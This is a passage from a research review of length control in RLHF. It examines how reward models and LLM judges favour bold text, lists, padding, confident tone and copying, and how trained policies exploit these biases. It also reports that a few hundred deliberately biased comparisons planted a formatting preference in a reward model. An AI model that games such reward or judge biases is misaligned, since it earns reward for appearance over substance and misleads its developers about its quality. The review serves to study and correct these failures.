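The last two rows are the most relevant to substitution. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases, including a bias towards length. The fine-tuning reduced the model's preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5%, but raised its preference for lists, which it didn't target, from 68.5% to 84%. That increase is well beyond sampling error, but we can't attribute it to the length correction because the fine-tuning targeted several biases at once.

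Formatting can also outweigh content. In two examples, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred a formatted version of A to the unchanged B. In one, a trigonometry problem, both answers reached the same result and B was more rigorous, but adding bold text to A was enough to reverse the preference. These two examples were selected, so we can't infer from them how common such reversals are.

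### A few hundred biased comparisons

The same group tested how much biased data it takes to produce a preference for a format. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback comparisons and deleted every one that contained the format. They then added a small number of comparisons in which an answer with the format beat the same answer without it, and trained a Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture.

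| Biased comparisons added | Chooses bold (%) | Chooses lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5 |

Even 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons, and roughly 100 were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. The paper also concludes from the first row that deleting every bold answer leaves a significant bias towards bold. The evidence for this is weak, because 57.5% of 200 pairs is only just outside the range expected by chance.

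The added comparisons were unusually effective because each pair differed only in format, so format was all the reward model could learn from them. Ordinary data, where content also varies, would probably require more comparisons. Even so, if developers correct length by adding short preferred answers to their data, and a few hundred of those answers happen to be bulleted, the reward model may learn to favour lists.

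### What training did to formatting

Best-of-N selection increased formatting modestly. The starting policy, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, already used a lot of formatting. With the reward model that the researchers had biased towards both bold text and lists, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The shares also rose with the reward model trained on data without bold text or lists.

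DPO had a similar effect. The researchers sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained the policy on these pairs. The policy used more bold text and more lists with all four reward models, including the one whose training data had formatted answers removed.

To see how the training method matters, they switched to a starting policy that rarely used bold text. Offline DPO collects all its comparisons once, from the starting policy. Iterative DPO collects them in three rounds, each time from the latest policy. PPO scores new answers throughout. The table gives the share of answers containing each format, with two policies from other groups for comparison:

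| Policy | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4 | 27.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 |
| Iterative DPO by Dong and colleagues | 41.5 | 48.7 |
| PPO by the OpenRLHF project | 7.9 | 57.4 |

Training can amplify a format that the starting policy almost never uses. If 0.37% of answers contain bold text, then about 1.8% of prompts will have at least one bold answer among five samples. That is roughly 370 of the 20,000 prompts in the first round of iterative DPO, similar to the few hundred comparisons that biased the reward model. After that round, bold answers are more common, so the next round contains more comparisons that favour them. This doesn't happen in offline DPO, because its comparisons are fixed before training.

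Correctness changed much less. Across the group's own three runs, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on the MATH benchmark and 0.6 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.6 points with iterative DPO and fell by 3.3 with PPO. This supports the paper's claim that a policy can change format more easily than content.

The closest available count of formatting under length control comes from the comparison policy from Dong and colleagues (2024). *From Lists to Emojis* reports that the group subtracted a length penalty from the reward when labelling its policy's answers. Under the comparison policy, bold text went from almost absent to 41.5% of answers, and lists went from 27% to 48.7%. If the penalty applied to this policy, it evidently didn't stop formatting from spreading.

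But there is no matching policy without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty made formatting grow faster or slower. The iterative DPO run in the table used the same code, starting policy and settings and ended with less bold text and more lists. But it used a different reward model, which the researchers had deliberately biased. FsfairX, a reward model from Dong's group, chose the bold version in 95.5% of the pairs described above. If that group used it for training, this preference alone could explain the increase in bold text.

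*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, also reports that lists became more common. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, in the hope that their errors differ and partly cancel out. The team trained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, turned each into a reward model, and used the five together to train policies with PPO.

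Ensembles did improve results overall. When an ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons.

On a dialogue task, however, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected answers. A developer who checked whether raters chose lists more often would have found nothing to correct. Lists may have scored well because they accompany something else that raters liked, one of the routes Moya and colleagues describe. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the ensemble's members scored these answers highly, so averaging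 their scores could not expose the error.

Neither study applied length control or compared list answers with others of the same length. Some of the increase in lists could therefore be a side effect of the policy writing longer, more thorough-looking answers. A length penalty might reduce that part of the increase and leave the rest.

### Separating format from quality

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model for format, adapting ODIN, the method that separates length from quality. The reward model produces two scores for each answer, one for quality and one for format. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. It also adds a term for format:

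|ρ(quality score, format count)| − ρ(format score, format count)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and the format count is, for example, the number of bold words. Training minimises this term, which pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with the count and the format score towards a high one. The quality score should then be usable as a reward by itself. (At this point the paper's text names the format score, apparently by mistake.)

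The method works less well for rare formats. Every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers in the preference data contain bold text. If the figure were 1%, a batch of 128 answers would have no bold text about 28% of the time, leaving the correlation undefined. In most other batches, one or two answers would determine the correlation. The training signal is therefore mostly noise, which damages what the reward model learns about quality.

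The researchers' fix is to group comparisons by whether they contain the format, and to skip the extra term when a batch has none. They tested each version on RewardBench after removing comparisons in which only one answer had the format:

| Correction | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Hard chat (%) | Chooses lists (%) | Chooses bold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 92.5 | 89.0 |
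| Bold, without grouping | 84.2 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 63.3 | not reported | 56.0 |
| Bold, with grouping | 98.0 | 88.6 | 83.3 | 72.5 | not reported | 54.5 |
| Lists, without grouping | 98.4 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 71.6 | 57.0 | not reported |
| Lists, with grouping | 98.4 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 72.9 | 54.0 | not reported |
| Both, with grouping | 97.2 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 72.8 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| Deleting all formatted comparisons | 92.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 52.5 | 49.0 |

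Without grouping, correcting for bold text lowered accuracy on chat by 14 points. Correcting for lists barely lowered accuracy, because lists are about 20 times more common than bold text in the data. Grouping removed nearly all of the accuracy loss from correcting for bold text. Deleting every comparison that contained either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

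The entries marked "not reported" would show whether substitution occurred. The paper doesn't report whether correcting only for bold text strengthened the preference for lists, or whether correcting only for lists strengthened the preference for bold text. It also doesn't report whether the reward model's preference for length changed. Correcting for both formats together brought both preferences close to 50%, so a joint correction can handle formats that developers have specified.

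They didn't train a policy on the corrected reward model either, but used it to rank eight existing models on AlpacaEval prompts. Compared with the ranking from an ordinary reward model, Llama-based models fell by one to three places, and the GPT-4 and Claude models rose. Format had therefore affected the original ranking, but this doesn't show what a policy trained on the corrected scores would write.

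### Copying and lost detail in summaries

Repetition includes copying from the prompt, which researchers can measure by comparing the answer with its source. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues found that PPO with an ensemble doubled both the length of summaries and the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its source. In the original data, people preferred summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly increased it.

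Copying hardly changed relative to length, however, since both doubled. The paper describes the measure as a common subsequence in one place and a common substring in another. This matters because a subsequence can skip characters, so a longer summary will tend to share a longer one with its source even if the policy hasn't started copying more. A length penalty that halved the summaries might bring the measure back down without changing how the policy writes. To show that copying had replaced length, a study would need to find more copying in summaries of the same length.

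In the same paper, the researchers trained a policy to summarize news using a reward for factual consistency, meaning that the source supports the summary's claims. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The policy seems to have learned to write vague summaries because they are less likely to contradict the source. There was no length penalty, so a reward for factuality alone can cause overcorrection, the loss of useful detail.

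How much detail the summaries lost depends on how it is measured. One passage in the paper refers to the share of summaries that contain any number, which would fall as summaries got shorter even if the writing stayed equally specific. A figure caption refers to the share of tokens that are numbers, which would not fall just because summaries got shorter, so only this measure would show that they also became vaguer.

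### Padding when a model is uncertain

A policy can also pad because it doesn't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) studied this in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* as "verbosity compensation", which they define as writing an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They tested 14 models on five question datasets. Every correct answer was one to three words long, so they counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. They checked 30 samples from each dataset by hand and found that this rule worked.

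GPT-4o was verbose on 29% of questions on average, ranging from 15% on one dataset to 50% on another. The least verbose model, Llama-3-70B, was verbose 14% of the time. Verbose answers were also less accurate, as measured by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the response. Their recall was 12 points lower on average, even though longer responses have more chances to include the right words. The gap did not appear in every case. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 9 points higher when verbose on one dataset.

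To test whether uncertainty caused this, the researchers measured how unpredictable each response was to the model that wrote it. For a model without public internals, they sampled several responses and measured how much those disagreed. Uncertainty rose with response length in all four models they tested this way. After looking at the first token of some responses, they suggest that when a model is confident, one informative token is clearly more likely than the others, and the model can stop after it. When the model is uncertain, the probabilities are spread out, so it may choose a safe word that restates the question or stays vague. A sentence rarely ends after such a word, so the model has to keep writing.

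Another result fits this explanation. The researchers replaced a small Mistral model's verbose answers with GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, and 16% of answers were still verbose. The figure would have been near GPT-4o's 29% if the two models were verbose on the same questions, and about 15% if they were verbose on unrelated questions. Which questions produce padding therefore seems to depend largely on the model. The overlap was somewhat greater in the other two pairs of models they tried.

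This matters for length control because some of the padding carries information. A reader can take a rambling answer as a sign of doubt, and a length penalty may remove that sign without correcting a wrong answer. This would be consistent with the rise in stated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues found under a token penalty. However, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* doesn't test any model before and after training with length control, or show that shortening an uncertain answer changes its accuracy. Hard questions could cause both the length and the errors.

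The study holds length roughly fixed only in that all its correct answers are short. It doesn't measure how much of a 200-token answer is redundant. One could measure this by deleting sentences and checking whether a reader loses anything, or by counting repeated phrases, and then compare penalised and unpenalised policies at the same token budget. None of the studies above does this.

### Restated questions and caveats

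The researchers identified five kinds of verbosity by hand: restating the question, vagueness, listing several possible answers, adding detail and adding format symbols. For example, when asked whether the genus Dracula or Pistacia has more species, a model replied "Pistacia has more species", which is wrong and longer than necessary. Another response gave the size of a dataset as "It is very large", when the correct answer was 3,029.

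The proportions varied a lot between datasets. Among verbose responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash that were not fully correct, 68% of those on an exam-style dataset repeated the question. On questions about research papers, the most common fault was listing several answers, at 48%. The policy may therefore drop one kind of padding in one setting and keep another elsewhere, and an average over all prompts would hide this.

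A program can estimate how much an answer restates the question by counting the words it shares with the prompt, either in the whole answer or only in the first sentence, where restatement usually occurs. Some overlap is not restatement, because a relevant answer has to use some of the question's words. Shinoda and colleagues included word overlap as one of their five features, but they reported it for pairs of fixed answers, not for the outputs of trained policies. Neither they nor Eisenstein and colleagues tracked restated questions before and after a length penalty.

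There is even less evidence on caveats. A program can count phrases such as "it may depend" or "I'm not sure" per answer and per 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking hedging phrases and formatting density in trained policies, though they counted neither in their own GRPO experiment. Of the 30 papers they surveyed, 12 report that a correction improved the trained policy but don't report the changes in other features needed to rule out substitution. Another 13 don't measure the quality of the trained policy's answers. In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the drop appeared in the group's own re-tests.

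A drop in the number of caveats could be good or bad, so researchers should count caveats separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Before length control, it hedges on 10 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it hedges on 5 and 15. The total has fallen from 40 to 20, removing 5 needless caveats from correct answers and 15 useful ones from wrong answers.

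### Agreement in shorter answers

Among the Reddit answers that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, those that an automatic judge labelled as endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest. When models gave only a verdict, endorsing answers were 15 characters shorter, and the 95% interval (30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer) included zero.

Endorsing answers are plausibly shorter because telling someone they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. The difference of 124.5 characters is about 30 tokens of English, so a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens would favor the endorsing answer by about 1.2 points. Whether that changes the policy depends on how many points the reward model gives for agreeing or disagreeing.

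The link between shorter answers and siding with the poster is observational, so it doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it more likely to side with the poster. The models that wrote these answers weren't trained with and without a length penalty for comparison. Critical replies could also be longer for another reason, for example if they include suggestions for how to apologise. A more direct test would be to have the same model answer the same posts under several token limits and count how often it endorses the poster at each limit.

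## Automatic judges comparing answers of equal length

Developers use language model judges to rank finished models and to label comparisons for training. If a judge still favours lists or a confident tone when both answers are equally long, a policy can keep earning reward from those features even with length control.

### Length and information

Hu and colleagues argue that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. To separate information from other qualities, they had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers while keeping the amount of information, which they measured by entropy, about constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical, rambling and toxic answers usually lost to GPT-4's ordinary answers, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more often than they lost.

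They then had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions within five word ranges. A GPT-4 judge compared each set with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested words | Average words | Entropy per answer | Plain win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
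| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The longest answers had more than six times as many words as the shortest but only about 25% more entropy. The plain win rate peaked at 600–800 words and then fell, which the paper attributes to very long answers becoming less consistent. So even this judge, a model from November 2023, did not reward length without limit. But entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from useless ones, so it can't show that the extra information helped the reader.

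### Matching the length of the reference answer

The five sets serve as reference answers in the group's benchmark, AdapAlpaca. The ordinary AlpacaEval benchmark compares every model with the same reference answer, however long the model's answer is. AdapAlpaca picks a reference from the same word range as the model's answer, so it compares a 520-word answer with a GPT-4 answer of 400–600 words.

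This removes most of the reward for padding. If a policy stretches a 350-word answer to 550 words without adding content, the answer is now compared with a longer, more informative reference. That reference is harder to beat. In the table above, GPT-4's answers in the 400–600 range beat its ordinary answers 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those in the range below.

Matching answer lengths changed some rankings. The group tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO training. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO won 8.3% of comparisons with answers averaging 283 words, while the 70-billion-parameter model without DPO won 7.3% with answers averaging 184 words. On AdapAlpaca, the larger model won 10.9% and the smaller one 9.0%. DPO still improved all three sizes of model, but its gain shrank from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest and from 8.3 to 7.0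 for the largest.

Twenty-five people who work with language models also judged the comparisons. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions. The "quality" instruction asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Judge, fixed reference (%) | People, fixed reference (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Judge, matched reference (%) | People, matched reference (%) |
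|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

With matched references, the judge came within about a point of the human raters on all three instructions. However, the matching is coarse. A 60-word answer falls into the same range as references averaging 146 words, so very short answers are still compared with longer ones.

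### Packing more into the same length

Answers to the "detailed" and "quality" instructions still won more than half of their comparisons at matched length. People agreed with the judge, so at least part of this advantage came from real quality. But a policy could exploit the judge's preference by fitting more separate points into the same number of words.

A 200-token answer to the earlier Python question can explain why the loop skips items, give two fixes and warn about memory, or it can name six fixes in a few words each and explain nothing. The second version has more distinct content, and a judge that counts points may rate it higher, although a beginner would probably learn less. Hu and colleagues didn't test this trade-off, because none of their prompts asked for more points and less explanation.

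*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about images favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The more informative answer was worse in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When that share was raised to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. If the two accuracies were 66% and 53%, for example, the judges would be right on about 89% of pairs where the more informative answer was better and only 17% of pairs where it was worse. The test didn't hold length fixed, and informative answers are usually longer, so some of the effect may come from length.

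### How far the regression goes

The length-controlled win rate estimates what a model's win rate would be if the compared answers were equally long, without requiring new reference answers. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This improves the overall ranking of models, but developers can still change a model's score by changing the length of its answers.

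*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained to obey word limits. The researchers based each prompt's limit on the shortest answer from three strong models, then scaled the limits down. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. This changed the score more than ordinary DPO training did, which raised the same starting model from 22.9% to 26.3%.

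The results from Hu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across the five word ranges, the plain win rate varied by 50 points and the length-controlled rate by 18, so the regression removed about two thirds of the variation. The regression gave an odd result for the longest answers, where the plain win rate fell by 4 points and the length-controlled rate by 18. At 913 words, almost every answer was probably much longer than the baseline's, so the regression had little data on comparisons of similar length.

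Neither result proves that all of the variation is error. A model that has to answer in 30 words may really give worse answers, and a good correction should preserve that difference.

Hu and colleagues go further and call the length-controlled win rate unreliable because it was 7 to 24 points away from human ratings of GPT-4's answers. But those raters compared answers of different lengths, and the regression tries to correct for that difference. Against human ratings at matched length, the gaps for GPT-4 shrink to between 2 and 10 points. The criticism holds better for concise answers from two other models. The regression gave Llama-3-70B a win rate of 25.7% and Qwen1.5-72B 31.0%, while human raters at matched length gave them 7.2% and 8.6%. It also ranked GPT-4's "detailed" answers above its "quality" answers, while human raters ranked them the other way whether or not lengths were matched.

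### Why formatting and tone remain

Suppose a judge scores each answer by adding points for its quality, length, bold text and confident tone. When two answers are equally long, the points for length cancel out, but the points for bold text and tone don't. If bold text is worth half a point, an answer that has it will beat an otherwise identical answer about 62% of the time. The regression behind the length-controlled win rate also adjusts for length but not for bold text or tone.

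*Play Favorites* (2025) measured how much judges overrate their own answers and those of related models. The judges' ratings also rose with length, so the researchers added a length term to their regression. The estimates of self-preference and family preference barely changed, so length did not explain them.

### Tests of formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured formatting preferences in five judges, mostly models from 2025. The judges compared 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, in both orders to cancel any preference for position. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

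Each pair in a second set of 50 contained an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long, with extra wording but no new facts. Here, a positive score means the judge preferred the longer version.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
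| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case of a judge that length control wouldn't fix. It slightly preferred the shorter answer, so there was no bias toward longer answers to remove, but it strongly preferred Markdown. Llama 3.3-70B had both preferences to about the same degree.

Markdown might make answers easier to read. To test this, two people judged 30 of the pairs, and they chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five automatic judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53%. The human sample is small, but its average would have to be far off to explain a gap as wide as Gemini's.

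Better prompts helped only partly. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the Markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining reasoning with a scoring rubric and showing the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human ratings on another benchmark from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown rose slightly, from the original 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while keeping a bias that a policy could exploit.

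GPT-4 Turbo, an older judge, chose the version of an answer with bold text in nearly 90% of the pairs in *From Lists to Emojis*. GPT-4o's near-neutral score suggests that automatic judges don't necessarily have a strong formatting preference, though the two tests used different formats and answers.

### Tests of confident wording and concrete detail

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each feature, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They measured how often a judge that had picked the better answer switched to the worse one after these edits. They excluded pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, which limited the difference in length but didn't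 eliminate it.

The table shows the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, for historical reference, and the other models are from 2025.

| Judge | Attractive formatting | Confident wording | Concrete detail | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
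| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 22.3 |

Formatting changed more verdicts than confident wording, detail or emotional tone for all five newer judges. Confident wording still misled them in roughly 6% to 18% of cases. Models fine-tuned for judging often did worse than general-purpose models. Prometheus, for example, changed 68% of its correct verdicts in the confident-wording test.

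To make sure that rewriting hadn't changed which answer was better, the researchers kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the original winner. Gemini had the strongest Markdown preference of any judge in Soumik's test. The filter removed any pair in which formatting changed Gemini's choice, so the formatting figures are probably too low.

Some of the changed verdicts are noise. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. If the added features had caused every change, almost all of the changes would have been from right to wrong.

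The results also depend heavily on the wording of the test. The Skywork reward model based on Llama lost 27 points of accuracy in the earlier tests when a hedge preceded the correct answer, but it changed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts here. The questions, hedges and measures all differed, so neither number is a general estimate of how much confidence raises reward.

### What current judges do with tone and padding

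Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) tested five language models from 2026 as judges: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison with older judges. They told every judge to ignore answer length.

For the tone test, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the length and conclusion the same. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice, which removes the noise that complicates JudgeBiasBench.

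The newer judges hardly reacted to the order of the answers, which had been a serious problem for the older models. But they reacted to emotional tone as strongly as the 2024 judges did.

The rewrites may have changed more than tone, though. An angry version that opens with a question about having to spell out the answer is also less clear, and a judge could reasonably mark it down. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the particular wording mattered. The test also doesn't cover confidence, since a sad or angry answer can sound as confident as a neutral one.

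Adding redundant sentences to the better answer made all five 2026 judges less likely to choose it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Averaged over the padding and tone tests, the newer judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Penalising padding may not be a mistake, because redundant text does make an answer worse. But if developers train on such a judge's verdicts and also apply a length penalty, they penalise the same words twice, which makes overcorrection more likely.

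These padding tests, like Soumik's, compare answers of different lengths. None of the studies measures whether a judge prefers repetition when both answers have the same number of words. None adds a caveat and removes an equal amount of text elsewhere, so the effect of caveats at fixed length is unknown. JudgeBiasBench's test of confident wording is the closest substitute.

### From a judge's preference to a trained policy

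None of these studies trained a policy on the verdicts it tested. They show that a feature can help an answer win comparisons, which a policy could exploit, but they don't show that any policy did.

The theory gives a rough estimate of how training could change Markdown use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.76 means that the Markdown version wins 88% of the time, counting ties as half a win. If a reward model reproduced those verdicts exactly, and a starting policy used Markdown in 10% of otherwise identical answers, the ideal trained policy would use it in 45% with β at 1. With GPT-4o as the judge, it would use Markdown in 12%. A policy that already formats nearly all its answers would change little with either judge, and real training can stop well short of the ideal.

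Counting changed verdicts can also underestimate the reward for a feature. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. They measured the effects of an emotional tone, a fake citation, a claim about majority opinion and a change in the order of the answers. In each test, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. The researchers point out that such shifts matter when developers use the probability as a training reward, because the reward changes even though accuracy tests don't detect a problem.

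## Win rates and task scores of length-controlled policies

A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the judge's preferences. A length-controlled policy may beat the model it started from and still lose to a policy trained without the correction. A draw with the uncorrected policy is a better result if that policy's answers are much longer. Studies of length control used different opponents, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

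### How well a reward for length alone does

Singhal and colleagues found that little of PPO's reward gain remained among answers of similar length, only about 2% on long-form question answering. To see whether win rates depended on length as well, they replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The content makes no difference. The targets were 156 tokens for question answering, 250 for technical questions and 120 for dialogue. Language models acting as raters then compared each policy with the model it started from:

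| Training reward | Question answering | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 257 tokens, 58% wins | 94 tokens, 63% wins |
| Length only | 118 tokens, 56% wins | 252 tokens, 59% wins | 98 tokens, 64% wins |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% wins | 248 tokens, 58% wins | 163 tokens, 51% wins |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward on every dataset. Beating the starting model, the usual evidence that preference training worked, therefore doesn't show here that the reward model taught the policy anything about content. On question answering, the learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did and scored about two points higher.

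Raters' length bias can't fully explain these results. On question answering and dialogue, the length-only policy won more often than picking the longest of eight samples, even though its answers were shorter. Without the KL penalty, its answers on those two datasets were longer and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive text, so the policy can reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers.

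### What balancing the data cost

The group also tried to remove the length signal from the training data. They sorted comparisons into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two answers, and discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often in matching bins. They then trained a new reward model on the balanced data and used it to train a policy.

| Measure | Question answering | Technical questions | Dialogue |
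|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward-model accuracy, before and after balancing (%) | 61.5 → 52.6 | 70.0 → 61.9 | 80.0 → 73.1 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Policy's answer length (tokens) | 230 → not reported | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |
| Wins against the uncorrected policy (%) | not reported | 57 | 44 |

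The result on technical questions is good evidence that answers can become shorter and better. The raters preferred the answers even though they were 42% shorter than the uncorrected policy's and shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens. Any rater bias towards longer answers would have made this result less likely.

On question answering, the length-balanced reward model was barely better than chance. The original model seems to have learned mostly length from those data, so removing it left little to train a policy on. On dialogue, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policy still lost to the one trained without balancing.

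Corrections during PPO did no better. The length penalty kept the reward from rising on two datasets. On dialogue, it cut answers to 72 tokens, and the policy won 44% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy, compared with 37% for the starting model. These comparisons did not match lengths, so some of the policy's losses may only reflect the raters' preference for longer answers.

### Comparing quality at each length

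*ODIN* (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, deals with this problem by comparing policies whose answers are of similar length. The researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's GPT-4 judge score against its average answer length. The best scores at each length form a front, which should be higher for a better training method.

Their own method uses a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for length. Zhang and colleagues adapted this model for formatting by replacing the length score with a format score. An extra term keeps the weights behind the two scores orthogonal, and the policy then trains only on the quality score.

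The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, which averages 220 tokens per answer, and trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs less memory. GPT-4 compared each policy with Vicuna on 300 open-ended prompts, in both answer orders. With both algorithms, ODIN's best policies scored higher than the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the search for the ordinary model was larger and included runs with reward clipping and a length penalty. The length penalty improved scores less than ODIN did, although the researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty.

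In a small human study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to those from a length-penalised policy of similar average length, at all three lengths tested. Each comparison used 60 prompts.

This is probably the strongest design in the literature for separating better answers from shorter ones. But the researchers didn't count bold text or confident wording, which can still sway a judge when answers are the same length.

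ODIN's reward model also kept some preference for long answers. Its correlation with length fell to −0.03, while its accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But it picked the better answer 82.4% of the time when that answer was longer and 45.4% of the time when it was shorter. Since the longer answer was better in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that the model chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. This preference is not visible in the near-zero pooled correlation. Longer answers may also have been better for reasons that ODIN correctly detected.

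Chen and colleagues also ran four capability tests, at average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. ODIN's policies scored about two points above Vicuna on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and within 0.2 points of it on the rest. At 260 tokens, the ordinary reward model's policy was slightly ahead of ODIN's on two of the four tests, although the researchers write that ODIN did better at every length. The tests show that ODIN preserved Vicuna's abilities, but they are weak evidence about its answers to everyday requests, where the judge's score matters.

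### Bias fitting and counterfactual pairs

Researchers claim higher win rates with shorter answers for later methods. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that earlier corrections wrongly assume that reward rises linearly with length. They trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts its score from length alone, and then retrained the reward model so that its scores would not correlate with those predictions. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell, so a constant penalty per token would penalize long answers too much.

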